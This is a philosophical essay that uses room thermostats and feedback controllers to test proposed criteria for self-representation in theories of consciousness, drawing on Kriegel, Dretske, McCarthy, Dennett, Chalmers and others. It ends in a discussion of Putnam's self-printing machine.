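# Thermostats, Governors and Feedback Controllers as Tests of What Counts as Self-Representation

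## Criteria for self-representation and how a simple machine can refute one

A system represents itself when one of its states is about that system or about another of the system's own states. A person who notices feeling tired does this, and on some views so does a phone that records its own battery charge. Several theories of consciousness require self-representation, holding that a mental state is conscious only if the creature in that state also represents that state. To apply such a theory to an animal or a computer program, an investigator needs a criterion for deciding whether the system represents itself. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed many criteria, and many of them are easy to meet.

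Feedback controllers are a good place to test these criteria because engineers know everything that goes on inside them. A feedback controller holds a quantity near a target value by measuring it and acting on the difference. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room, and a governor does it with the speed of a steam engine. If a thermostat meets a proposed criterion, nobody can credit the result to an undiscovered inner process, so the dispute has to be about whether the criterion correctly describes self-representation.

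### Representation and error

The needle of a car's fuel gauge represents the amount of fuel in the tank. The needle's position is the representing state, the fuel is what that state is about, and the state can be wrong. If the float sticks, the needle may point to half while the tank is empty. The gauge is then wrong because the needle's position still stands for half a tank.

A representation, unlike an ordinary effect, can be wrong. The depth of a puddle depends on how much rain has fallen, but if somebody fills the puddle with a hose, its depth does not misrepresent the rainfall.

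For a system to represent itself, one of its states must be about the system or about one of the system's states. Usually the representing state and the represented state are different, as when a phone's memory stores a figure for its battery's charge. In a stricter case, a single state would be about itself. Philosophers also speak of metarepresentation, which is the representation of another representation, such as a thought about a perception. The phone's battery represents nothing, so a figure for its charge could be self-representation without being metarepresentation.

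### Why same-order theories need states that represent themselves

According to what philosophers call the transitivity principle, a conscious mental state is one whose subject is in some way aware of being in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives David Armstrong's example of a driver as part of the case for this principle. A driver deep in conversation can cover several miles and then "come to" with no memory of the road. The driver must have seen the road, or the car would have crashed, but the seeing seems to have been unconscious.

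Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, sets out the standard argument that a subject must represent its own conscious states. A state of which the subject is completely unaware is unconscious, so a subject must be aware of any conscious state it is in. Awareness of something involves representing it, so the subject must also represent that state. Fred Dretske, among others, rejected the first step, arguing that a state can be conscious without its subject being aware of it.

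Those who accept the argument disagree about where the representation is. Higher-order theorists such as David Rosenthal place it in a second mental state, a thought about the first one. Kriegel defends a same-order theory, on which the state and the awareness of it are connected more closely than cause and effect. The closest connection is identity, and on the identity version of the theory, a mental state M is conscious if and only if M is an appropriate representation of itself.

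This view is attractive partly because it seems to stop a regress. Suppose awareness of an experience is a second state. If that second state must also be conscious, it needs a third state directed at it, and so on. If it can be unconscious, it is puzzling how people know that awareness accompanies their experiences. Joseph Levine, reviewing Kriegel's later book on the theory, thinks ordinary introspection answers this puzzle well enough. Kriegel also appeals to immediacy. People seem to be aware of their experiences directly, whereas a second state caused by the first would arrive only at the end of a causal process.

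The word "appropriate" matters because a patient may learn in therapy of a repressed emotion, and so represent it, while the emotion stays unconscious. Kriegel concludes that representing a mental state is necessary but not sufficient for it to be conscious.

Kriegel raises a difficulty for the identity version. A theorist who claims that conscious states represent themselves should be able to explain how, preferably with the same tools that explain other mental representation. Naturalistic accounts, which try to explain content in terms the natural sciences could accept, generally require a causal relation between a representation and what it represents. A perception of a tree is about the tree partly because the tree caused it, but no state causes itself.

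Levine remarks that on a causal account, either everything represents itself or nothing does. If a state must be caused by what it represents, nothing represents itself, because no state causes itself. If the theorist relaxes the requirement to covariation, so that a state represents whatever it varies with, then everything represents itself, since every state varies perfectly with itself. A stone's warmth would represent itself, and could never misrepresent itself because it could never differ from itself.

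Kriegel avoids this problem by dividing the conscious state into parts, one of which represents another. Peter Carruthers offered another solution, in a theory he has since given up, by proposing that what a state represents depends partly on what other systems do with it. A perception of red available to a faculty for thinking about minds would then represent both red and the experience of red. Both solutions rely on one part of a system causing, tracking or using another, which are relations that an engineer could draw on a diagram and that also hold between parts of machines.

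### The parts of a feedback loop

Control engineers have a small vocabulary for such diagrams. Take a heated room with a dial on the wall set to 20 °C. The room is the plant, the thing under control. Its temperature is the regulated variable, and 20 °C is the set point. A sensor turns the temperature into a reading, say 18. A comparison subtracts the reading from the set point, and the result, 2, is the error signal. The controller responds to the error signal by acting on the plant, in this case by switching on a heater. The room warms up, the reading changes, and the cycle begins again:

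set point → comparison → error signal → controller → plant → sensor → back to the comparison

*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) describes a thermostat in much the same steps and counts it as a minimal observer because it senses, processes and acts. The arrangement is feedback because the sensed effect of one action shapes the next. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it will go on heating a room that is already too hot.

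A feedback loop can produce error signals without any part of it misrepresenting anything. An error signal of 2 means that the room is two degrees too cold, and the sensor may be right about that. The kind of error that matters for representation would occur if the sensor read 18 in a room at 20.

It also matters whose state the regulated variable is. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) distinguishes extrinsic regulation, as when a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, from intrinsic regulation, as when an organism regulates its own body temperature. The two control loops can look the same in a diagram, but only the organism is regulating itself, so only its regulated variable could be something the system represents about itself. This distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary, because the thermostat, heater and room together also form a system,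 and the room's temperature is one of that system's states.

### Five liberal criteria

A liberal criterion is a proposed sufficient condition for self-representation that very simple systems appear to meet. Five are common, often as one clause of a longer definition. In the list, x is a state of some system and s is a signal elsewhere in the same system.

1. Covariation with one's own state: s varies with x, so that anyone who knew s could work out something about x.
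2. A causal link from the state to an accurate signal about it: x brings s about, and s is correct about x.
3. The function of carrying that information: s is there, through design, evolution or learning, because it carries information about x.
4. Use of the signal to correct error: the system acts on s so as to bring x closer to a wanted value.
5. Containing a model of oneself: some structure in the system corresponds to the system's own states and to the way they change.

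Covariation is the oldest and weakest of the five criteria. Dretske and Jerry Fodor both started from it but added conditions, because covariation alone leaves no obvious room for error. Once a signal stops varying with a state, it no longer represents that state at all, even wrongly. Robert Van Gulick nevertheless proposed something close to the bare criterion, suggesting that animals might represent their own mental states implicitly, simply through the way those states interact and guide behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this threatens to let in every creature with a mind, however simple, since mental states always carry information about one another, and behaviour such as drinking carries information about thirst.

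A current example is the Digital Consciousness Model, a statistical tool that combines 13 perspectives on consciousness with experts' answers on 206 indicators. One indicator, "Goal Representation Detection", concerns whether a system has internal representations that correlate with the goals it is pursuing (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*). A researcher could establish this correlation by measuring the system's activity from outside, even if the system makes no use of it.

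The causal criterion also requires the state to cause its representation. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, apply this criterion to a language model's statements about itself. They count a statement as introspective when an internal state leads, through some causal process, to an accurate description of that state. This rules out lucky guesses and models that merely repeat what people tend to write about themselves. Even a simple device can meet the criterion. A warning light that comes on because a battery is low is accurate, and the state it indicates caused it to come on.

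Appealing to function helps explain how a representation can be wrong. A broken fuel gauge still has the function of indicating fuel, so it makes sense to call its reading wrong. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau built theories of content on this idea. Attention schema theory, developed by the psychologist Michael Graziano, also appeals to function. As Shiller and colleagues summarise it, consciousness comes from an internal model of how the system distributes its attention, and the model has the function of controlling that attention. But an engineer can give a component the function of indicating the machine's own temperature in an afternoon. A theorist who counts only functions that come from evolution or learning has to explain why a part's history should matter so much when the part does the same work.

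François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, quoted by Comșa and Shanahan, define introspection as a process by which a cognitive system represents its own current mental states so that the information is available for "online behavioural control". This is close to the fourth criterion, use of the signal to correct error. But the definition already contains the word "represents", so it yields a criterion for self-representation only if use in control is what makes a state representational. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) gives a blunter functionalist version, in which self-monitoring is adaptive control with a "self-indexed" loop, meaning that the system marks some process as its own. The paper concedes that a thermostat passes a test that requires only comparison with a set point and adjustment of the output.

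Self-models are most prominent in current assessments of consciousness, such as the Digital Consciousness Model. A system meets that model's "Self-Representations" indicator if its representations or models of itself differ in structure or function from its representations of other things. Dedicated circuits, data structures or processing pathways all count. The indicator is evidence for a broader feature, "Self-Modeling", which carries the heaviest weights available under the model's higher-order perspective. Having the feature is overwhelming evidence for consciousness on that perspective, and lacking it is overwhelming evidence against. Outside such assessments, people sometimes arrive at the criterion through Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) reports that some use the theorem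 to argue for machine consciousness.

The Digital Consciousness Model does not offer any of these as a sufficient condition. Shiller and colleagues think it premature to call any observable indicator necessary or sufficient, so they treat an indicator only as raising or lowering the probability that a system is conscious. They also acknowledge that there are "fairly trivial ways of satisfying each perspective on consciousness", and they leave it to the experts they survey to judge how much a system must do to qualify. A simple machine that meets an indicator therefore does not refute the model, but it can show that the indicator, read literally, is weak evidence, because a system can meet it for reasons that have nothing to do with consciousness.

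### The argument from a simple machine

The general form of the objection comes from the philosopher Henry Shevlin's *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*. Suppose a theory holds that some mechanism is sufficient for having conscious states. If a computer scientist can build a simple system that has the mechanism but is not conscious, then the mechanism is not sufficient and the theory is false. Shevlin thinks versions of this objection threaten most leading theories that identify consciousness with a cognitive process. Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar complaint in *AI and Consciousness* under the name "Problem of Minimal Instantiation". He argues that tiny AI systems seem to satisfy most theories, partly because the theories do not specify how much of anything is enough or what kinds of self-representation would do.

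The argument carries over to self-representation with small changes:

- The criterion is sufficient: whatever meets it represents itself.
- This machine meets the criterion.
- This machine does not represent itself.
- So the criterion is not sufficient.

The argument is valid. Shevlin had to offer the original as a conditional challenge because many theories of consciousness are too vague for anyone to prove that a simple system implements them. With a thermostat or a governor, one can examine the parts and check whether it meets the criterion. The conclusion is also more modest than Shevlin's. It rules out one proposed sufficient condition for self-representation, which a same-order theorist can give up while keeping the theory.

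The adapted argument is weaker in its claim that the machine does not represent itself. Most people are fairly sure that a robot built over a weekend is not conscious, but far fewer have a firm opinion on whether it represents its own states, since engineers freely use the word "represent" for gauges and memory registers. A critic therefore needs to give a reason for denying that it does. The objection that currents and temperatures already predict everything the machine does, leaving nothing for self-representation to explain, proves too much, because a complete enough description of a brain might leave nothing for human thought to explain either. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) notes a parallel worry that if a system's physical dynamics explain all its behaviour, consciousness explains none of it. Better reasons are specific to the device.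 Perhaps the signal is about the room and not the thermostat, or perhaps nothing could count as the signal being wrong about the machine.

People arguing about simple machines often confuse failing to represent oneself with failing to be conscious. A system can represent itself without being conscious. Kriegel's example of a therapy patient shows that even in a human being a represented state may stay unconscious, and Comșa and Shanahan are willing to credit a language model with a minimal form of introspection while presuming that no conscious experience accompanies it. If Dretske was right, a creature might also have conscious states and represent none of them.

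Two recent discussions of thermostats address whether they are conscious but don't settle whether they represent themselves. *From Maps to Metabolism* grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the sense the theorem requires, and observes that nobody concludes it is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) assesses a thermostat against 37 indicators. Judged generously, the thermostat meets two of them, responses that scale appropriately and a kind of homeostatic regulation, and its probability of being conscious is calculated as 0.000. That figure is not much of a discovery, because the thermostat was used as an obvious negative case that any sensible framework should get right.

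### Three replies and what they cost

Shevlin sorts the possible replies into three, and all of them have counterparts for self-representation.

A defender of a criterion can accept that the simple machine meets it. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a simple grid of logic gates, if large enough, would score arbitrarily high on integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, Giulio Tononi, the theory's founder, agreed that such a system would be conscious. Albantakis, who works on the same theory, argues that any complete theory of consciousness must imply some simplest conscious system, and that adding a size limit or complexity threshold just to avoid an awkward result is unscientific. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) takes the same position on bacteria and engineered controllers. If one of them met all of its theory's conditions, it would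 have a correspondingly minimal point of view, and the theory adds no complexity threshold to exclude it.

Shevlin sees two problems with calling such a simple machine conscious. Consciousness is usually thought to bring some moral status, which is a lot to grant a machine built in a weekend. And if a theory of consciousness is meant to put our existing judgements in order, it fails when it overturns the firmest of them. These problems are less serious if the claim is only that a thermostat represents itself, because hardly anyone thinks that self-representation is enough to have moral claims. But if thermostats represent themselves, self-representation alone can't distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones, and the theorist has to look for the difference in the kind of self-representation, as Kriegel's mature theory does. As Levine reports it, a conscious state must represent itself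 non-derivatively, meaning that, unlike printed words, it doesn't get its content from an interpreter. It must also represent itself specifically, as that one state and not as one of a group, and essentially, in the way that "I" or "this very state" does and a description does not. The theory would depend on these conditions, which are much harder to check in a wiring diagram than self-representation alone.

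A defender can instead deny that the machine meets the criterion. Shevlin imagines a computer scientist who tries to build Rosenthal's higher-order theory from a camera, a unit that models the surroundings, and a monitor that records which state the modelling unit is in. Rosenthal could answer that the modelling unit's states are not mental qualities and the monitor's records are not thoughts. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* makes this kind of reply about the ordinary thermostat, though it accepts the verdict on more capable controllers. A technician can swap one thermostat for an equivalent without changing how the room is controlled, so the device has no accumulated history of consequences that the swap could interrupt. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* asks instead where the set point came from, and treats one that a designer imposed as a mark of mere engineering.

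The reply can be fair, but the defender must now explain the extra ingredient, such as what makes something a thought or what makes a set point the system's own. Somebody may then build a simple machine that satisfies that account too. Shevlin adds that the reply suits some theories better than others. "Thought" is an everyday notion, so it is unsurprising that defining it takes independent work. But theorists introduced "attention schema" and "global workspace" (a hub that broadcasts information to the rest of the system) as technical terms for explaining consciousness, so it is hard for them to argue that the terms still need defining. For the five liberal criteria, the reply amounts to a concession, because adding a condition to exclude the machine replaces the original criterion with a different one.

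Finally, a defender can agree that the machine meets the criterion and lacks the property, but say that the theory was only ever about human beings. Albantakis describes this choice for global workspace theory, borrowing a distinction from Jonathan Birch. On a cautious reading, a global workspace is sufficient for consciousness in healthy human adults, and the theory implies nothing about other systems, so no machine can be a counterexample. On an ambitious reading, a workspace is evidence of consciousness wherever it occurs.

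Shevlin points out that it is also incomplete even as an account of humans. If the same mechanism produces consciousness in people but not in a robot, people must have something else that makes the difference, and the theory leaves it out. A restricted criterion for self-representation has the same gap. If everyone already agrees that a creature has a mind, the criterion might separate the creature's states about itself from its states about the world. But it could not help anyone decide whether a thermostat, a bee or a language model represents itself, and those are the cases people wanted a criterion for.

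## The room thermostat

The older kind of room thermostat contains a strip of two metals, often brass and steel, bonded face to face. Brass expands more than steel when heated, so the strip bends as it warms. A clamp holds one end, and the free end carries an electrical contact. As the strip cools, it bends back until its contact touches a second one, which completes a circuit and starts the heater. Turning the dial moves the second contact, which changes how far the strip must cool before the two meet.

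Suppose the dial is set to 20 °C, and the heater comes on when the strip cools to 19.5 and goes off when it warms to 20.5. On a cold morning the room is at 18, the contacts are touching and the heater is on. The heater stays on as the room warms past 19.5, because a small magnet holds the contacts together until the strip pulls hard enough to part them at 20.5. The room then cools through 20 with the heater off, and at 19.5 the contacts snap together again. Without a gap between the two switching temperatures, the heater would keep starting and stopping.

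The dial sets the position of one contact and the temperature sets the position of the other. The distance between them serves as the error signal, without any part of the device subtracting one number from another.

### A lamp beside the strip

If a lamp next to the thermostat keeps the strip 3 °C warmer than the room, the strip reaches 20.5 °C when the room is at 17.5 °C, and the heater goes off. It comes on again when the room falls to 16.5 °C. The thermostat is working exactly as before and the strip stays near 20 °C, but the room stays near 17 °C and anybody sitting there is cold.

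Does the strip misrepresent the room as being at 20, or does it only bend, as any such strip would at that temperature?

On a covariation account, the strip bends but does not misrepresent the room's temperature. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, a commentary on Fred Dretske's theory of representation, explains that one event indicates another, in Dretske's sense, only if it would not have happened without the other. Nothing can therefore indicate what is not the case. Before the lamp arrived, a certain bend in the strip indicated a room at 20 degrees. With the lamp on, the strip bends that far in a room at 17, so the bend no longer indicates a room at 20. If the lamp is never switched off, the strip still follows the room's temperature, three degrees too high, and anyone who knew about the lamp could correct for it. If people switch the lamp on and off, the bend indicates only that the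 room is either at 20 with the lamp off or at 17 with it on. Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, discusses this difficulty, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a state represents whatever reliably causes it, every apparent error becomes a correct representation of a longer list of causes.

Dretske's remedy was to add function. In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, Dretske (1984) defines a representational system as one whose function is to indicate how things stand with some other object, condition or magnitude. The definition is broad enough to include doorbells and dashboard tachometers, which Dretske accepted. The strip qualifies because the manufacturer put it there to indicate the room's temperature. Like a broken fuel gauge, it keeps its function when it fails, so on this account the strip in the lamplit room misrepresents the temperature.

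Dretske also separated the topic of a representation from its comment on that topic, and asked which comments affect what a control system does. The topic here is the room's temperature, and the comment is that it is above or below the setting. Under the lamp, the strip wrongly represents the room as warmer than the setting, and this error switches off the heater. A picture of a black horse hung over a hole in the wall also has a topic and a comment, but what it depicts doesn't affect how well it covers the hole. A picture of a white cow would work equally well.

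The weak point is deciding what the function is. Stich describes a rat that has learned to press a bar for food when a light comes on. A state in its brain indicates that the light is on, that the experimenter has closed a switch and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich sees no way to tell which of these the state has the function of indicating. The strip raises the same problem. Its bend normally indicates the temperature of the room, of the air by the wall and of the strip itself. If its function is to indicate its own temperature, the lamp causes no error. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, went further and argued that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails.

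The problem of settling what a state represents is less serious for a thermostat than for a rat, because people made the device and can say what it is for. The dial is marked in degrees, and people buy thermostats to control the temperature of a room rather than to measure the strip's. But the strip's content then comes from the intentions of designers and customers, and Kriegel's mature theory rules this out by requiring conscious states to represent themselves non-derivatively.

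The two accounts also disagree about whether the thermostat represents itself. On the bare covariation account it does, because the contacts touch when the strip is cold and part when it is warm, so one part of the device carries information about the state of another. The lamp does not change this. Any machine in which one part affects another would also represent itself on this account, including a door handle and its latch. On the function account the thermostat does not represent itself, because the contacts have the job of switching a heater and the strip has the job of indicating the temperature of the room, and neither has the job of indicating anything about the thermostat.

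### McCarthy, Searle and Dennett on the thermostat's beliefs

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", went beyond representation and credited thermostats with beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascribed beliefs should be reasonably consistent and come from observation or from other beliefs, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. There should also be no more beliefs than are needed to account for the behaviour, which rules out ascribing any to stones.

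By these standards McCarthy gave a simple thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs them to understand a thermostat, but they have the modest advantage of applying to every thermostat, however it measures temperature. To allow for errors in the thermometer, McCarthy would instead ascribe one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. In the lamplit room, the thermostat would then believe that the room is at 20 when it is at 17. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, which McCarthy drafted in 1983, quotes an electric blanket manufacturer who found this way of talking useful. The instructions warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and leave the bed too cold.

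McCarthy was much less willing to ascribe beliefs about the thermostat itself. In his view, it has no opinion on whether the heat is on and does not believe that it believes the room is too hot. The 1983 draft adds that it doesn't know it is a thermostat. This follows from the rule about having as few beliefs as possible, because crediting the device with a belief about itself would not help anyone predict when it will switch. When a stuck valve overheated part of McCarthy's own house, the control system failed to shut off the hot water, but he saw no reason to say it knew that it had failed. He thought a better system would know about "its own state of health", and that this one did not.

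In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) disputes the claim that thermostats have beliefs. He asks readers to consider what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He thinks people talk as if it had beliefs because tools are extensions of human purposes, so people naturally describe tools in terms of those purposes. He also argues that a theory of mind on which thermostats have beliefs can't explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, which is what it was supposed to explain.

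Searle's central claim is that humans have beliefs, thermostats don't, and any theory that denies this is false. He openly offers no argument for it. McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) replies that Searle has misunderstood the proposal, which doesn't extend to telephones and light switches. McCarthy would ascribe beliefs to a system only where doing so is the best way to express what somebody knows about it. A child who learns that a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot" has learned something true and useful. McCarthy compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need numbers if sets never had more than one member, but a theory of number would be worse without 0 and 1.

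The comparison with numbers is a good answer to Searle's worry that the mind would be everywhere, since we can count 1 as a number and still easily tell it from a million. But it doesn't show that the thermostat's beliefs are anything more than a convenient description.

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) rejects the choice between real beliefs and convenient descriptions. He holds that a believer is any system whose behaviour people can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A lectern doesn't qualify, because treating it as wanting to stay where it is predicts only what everyone already knew. A thermostat barely qualifies. Dennett playfully grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then argues that they have little content. The same mechanism, attached to different parts, could control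 the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so all it really believes is that something is too much one way or the other.

Dennett then improves the device by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the mechanism could do without internal changes, until it is hard to imagine it working anywhere except in a heated building. Its states are then about heat and this room in a much fuller sense, but Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which real representation begins.

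Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a sharper limit. Saying that an animal wants food is worthwhile when it gives one explanation for many kinds of behaviour, triggered by many kinds of stimulus, that have no single mechanical explanation. By that test, the simple thermostat has no beliefs, because the bending of one strip explains everything it does.

Most of Dennett's additions give the device more to do with the world outside it. An exception is some geography, which would let it conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learned that its own location was Winnipeg in December. This is the first state in the story with any claim to be about the device itself, and it depends on a good deal of other knowledge. The claim to a belief about the boiler is weaker than it looks, and McCarthy was probably right to withhold it. The closed contacts switch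 the boiler on, but if someone cuts the wire they stay closed beside a cold boiler, and nothing in the thermostat responds until the room cools. The contacts issue a command and carry no news of whether it worked. (A thermostat with a second sensor is another matter.)

### Chalmers's argument that a thermostat might have experiences

David Chalmers takes the thermostat seriously as a candidate for consciousness. Dan Lloyd had used a small neural network as a model of conscious experience, and in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What Is It Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asks why anyone should stop at a network. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output, and it distinguishes hot from cold, which is one of the most important distinctions in temperature.

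The serious part of the argument proceeds by elimination. Suppose experience requires some particular kind of processing. It can't require the ability to report, because dogs and cats presumably have experiences. It probably doesn't require the ability to think about one's own experiences, because a dog may lack that ability and still see perfectly well. Appealing to complexity doesn't help unless someone explains what the complexity is for. And if dogs have experiences, it is hard to find a reason to deny them to mice, and then to flies. The essential part of human colour vision seems to be that the brain makes certain discriminations and uses them to control behaviour. A very simple system can do that, so Chalmers concludes that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

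Chalmers acknowledges that even if the thermostat did have experiences, its wiring would not explain why, and he thinks the same would be true of a more complicated model.

A higher-order or same-order theorist will object to the step about dogs. Chalmers allows that a creature might have experiences while thinking only about the world, which these theories deny. His thermostat would therefore be conscious without representing itself, so his argument does not support attributing self-representation to thermostats. It does weaken the case for treating self-representation as a requirement for experience. If a dog can have experiences without representing itself, there is less reason to look for self-representation as a sign of experience in a machine.

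In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette raises different objections. The first draws on the television series *Bewitched*, in which a witch twitches her nose and everyone else freezes. Brette argues that nobody could experience anything while frozen, so something in a fixed state such as "hot" can't either. This seems too quick, because a thermostat's strip moves continuously as the room warms and cools, even if its contacts have only two positions. The example could show at most that a thermostat has no experience between changes.

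Brette's other objection is stronger. Someone could replace the temperature sensor with a different sensor, or with a random number generator, and the rest of the thermostat would work the same way. Only an outside observer can connect its states with temperature, so the thermostat can't be conscious of temperature. A commenter on Brette's post replies that people see flashes of light when current is injected into their visual cortex. Artificial input doesn't stop a person from having experiences, and it is unclear why it would stop a thermostat. This reply supports Chalmers on whether a thermostat could have experience at all, but it doesn't answer Brette's objection that the experience couldn't be of temperature.

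Brette also imagines a tiny scientist inside the thermostat that sees only whether the signal is hot or cold. In an ordinary thermostat, the signal automatically determines the heating, so the scientist has only one fact to observe and can never discover what the heater does. If the scientist could choose when to heat, it would learn that heating changes the signal after a delay, and would have the beginnings of a concept of temperature. It could also begin to distinguish its own actions from other events, which an ordinary thermostat cannot do.

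### Where the thermostat ends

Another commenter told Brette that under a recent version of integrated information theory, the thermostat would have no consciousness, because signals pass through it in one direction without looping back. Brette answered that the flow is not exactly one-way if one includes the surroundings. The signal loops back through the heater and the air.

The boundary matters for self-representation too. If the heater and the room count as part of the system, the strip indicates one of the system's own states. On the function account, the system then has self-representation that it lacked under the narrower boundary, even though nothing physical has changed.

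Glanville (1982), in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, denies that there is a fixed boundary between the thermostat as controller and the room as what it controls. The thermostat controls the heating, but the heating also partly controls the thermostat, because it helps to produce the room temperature that makes the thermostat switch. Which of them counts as the controller depends on one's point of view.

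Glanville is right that causes run all the way round the loop, but the thermostat and the room affect each other in somewhat different ways. Turning the dial to 22 makes the room settle at about 22. The weather, acting through the room, determines how long the heater runs each hour, but nothing in the room corrects that running time towards a target value. We can therefore identify which part holds the set point without appealing to a point of view. This doesn't show whether the room is part of the system that is supposed to represent itself.

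A criterion for self-representation may be right even if its result depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A country's exports change if its borders do, but that doesn't make exports unreal. Similarly, "the thermostat does not represent itself" and "the heated house represents its own temperature" are about different things, so they could both be true. But a boundary can be drawn around any instrument and whatever it measures. A rain gauge represents rainfall in a garden, for example, and the gauge and garden together represent their own rainfall. Unless a criterion restricts which boundaries count, every representation belongs to some system that represents itself.

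*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* similarly argues that each claim about consciousness must specify which physical process the evidence is about. The paper allows that signs of consciousness may help to locate the right boundary, and that a new boundary may change which signs belong together. It objects to assuming a boundary just because a product has a single name. By the same rule, a defender of the function account should say what makes something one system before asking what its parts are for.

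A house has some claim to count as a system that represents itself, since it has walls, people built it as a unit, and its heating exists to keep it warm. Someone who accepts Dretske's account could reasonably conclude that a heated house represents its own temperature, much as a car with a tachometer represents the speed of its own engine. But nothing in the house marks the temperature as its own. If an electrician moved the thermostat next door and left it wired to the original heater, the strip would bend and work its contacts as before, though it would now indicate the neighbour's temperature. The house represents itself only in the sense that the temperature it represents happens to be its own. This falls well short of the essential self-representation that Kriegel's theory requires, in which a state represents itself as "this very state".

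### The thermostat as a negative test case

People who design tests for consciousness now use thermostats as a case the test should reject. *From cacophony to hierarchy* compares a thermostat, which met two of its 37 indicators and scored zero, with a healthy human adult, who meets all 37 and scores 1.000.

The model behind these figures sorts the indicators into five levels of description, from outward behaviour to an organism's interactions with its environment. It calculates a probability of consciousness at each level, then averages these probabilities, weighting each level by how likely it is to be the one that matters. The thermostat's probability rounds to zero at every level, so the average does too, whatever the weights.

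The score is calculated by rules, but from inputs that are judgements. The paper marks 35 indicators absent without arguing for each, and says that the patterns in its examples are illustrative. The absent indicators include a self-model and a world model, although some people would say that a thermostat contains a model of its room. The paper also warns that if a system has no means of showing an indicator, its failure to show it should not count as evidence either way. A thermostat cannot hold a conversation, yet the example counts its failure to pass conversational tests as absence. Correcting this would probably leave the score close to zero, since the thermostat also lacks indicators that need no language. But if the score had been high, readers would have blamed the model used to calculate it and still thought that thermostats are unconscious.

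To that extent, the exclusion of the thermostat rests on intuition, as it did for Searle. It is reasonable to test a criterion by checking that it excludes the thermostat, but the test gives no reason to believe that the thermostat should be excluded. Larry Hauser, in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, accepts that a proposed criterion must be applied to people and machines alike, because applying it only to machines begs the question. A principled exclusion would state a condition and show that people meet it and the thermostat doesn't.

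The function account can give a reason, rather than just an intuition, for saying that people represent themselves and a room thermostat does not. Human muscles contain sensors whose function is to indicate how far the muscles have stretched, so people have parts that are there to indicate their own states. The thermostat has a part for indicating the room's temperature but none for indicating anything about itself. This reason would no longer apply if an engineer added a sensor to the switch.

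## A thermostat that monitors its own switch

An engineer could add one. The device is a thought experiment, but its parts are ordinary. In this design, the strip's contacts carry only a small current, which runs through the coil of a relay, a switch operated by an electromagnet. When the contacts touch, the coil pulls down an arm that connects the heater to the mains. When they part, the current stops and a spring lifts the arm.

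The second sensor is a small lever resting on the arm. When the arm is down, the lever presses a switch that lights a lamp marked "heating" and starts a timer. When the arm goes up, the lamp goes out and the timer returns to zero. If the timer reaches two hours, it cuts the power to the heater and the coil until somebody presses a reset button.

The timer is there because sparks can weld a relay's contacts together. The heater would then keep running in a hot room, because the strip can only stop the current in the coil, and that would not separate the contacts. McCarthy thought a better control system would know about its own state of health, and this thermostat at least responds to its own.

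The heated house represented its own temperature only if the room counted as part of the system. The thermostat avoids this objection because the relay it monitors is inside its own case. A critic could still count only the lever, lamp and timer as the system, and say that they monitor something outside it. But that standard would also rule out most human self-representation, because the nerve endings that register a muscle's stretch are not the muscle.

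The lamp easily meets four of the five liberal criteria. It varies with the relay, the relay causes it to light, the lever is there to carry information about the relay's state, and the timer uses the signal to end a state that has gone on too long. The two-hour limit is at most a very crude model of how the relay should behave. The lamp can also misrepresent the thermostat. If the lever jams, the lamp stays lit while the relay is open.

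### Putnam's machine and Armstrong's scanner

In 1960, Hilary Putnam discussed a machine that prints its own state. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a table of instructions, and its logical state determines which instructions apply. The instructions for state A might include printing "I am in state A". Richard Rorty, in *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014), recounts that Putnam compared such logical states with human mental states, and used the comparison to explain how a machine could match the "privacy" of the mental. It would be odd to ask how the machine found out that it was in state A, because printing the sentence is part of what a machine in that state does. Similarly, people in pain don't usually gather evidence before saying so.

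The lamp is different, because a lever comes between it and the relay. To copy Putnam's machine, the engineer would remove the lever and wire the lamp to the heater's own supply, so that switching on one switched on the other. That would come closer to the immediacy that Kriegel wants from self-awareness, but it would leave fewer ways for the lamp to be wrong. However, Putnam (2010) argues in *The mental life of some machines* that the puzzles about mind and body arise for any computing system of a certain richness and complexity, and a thermostat is too simple to qualify.

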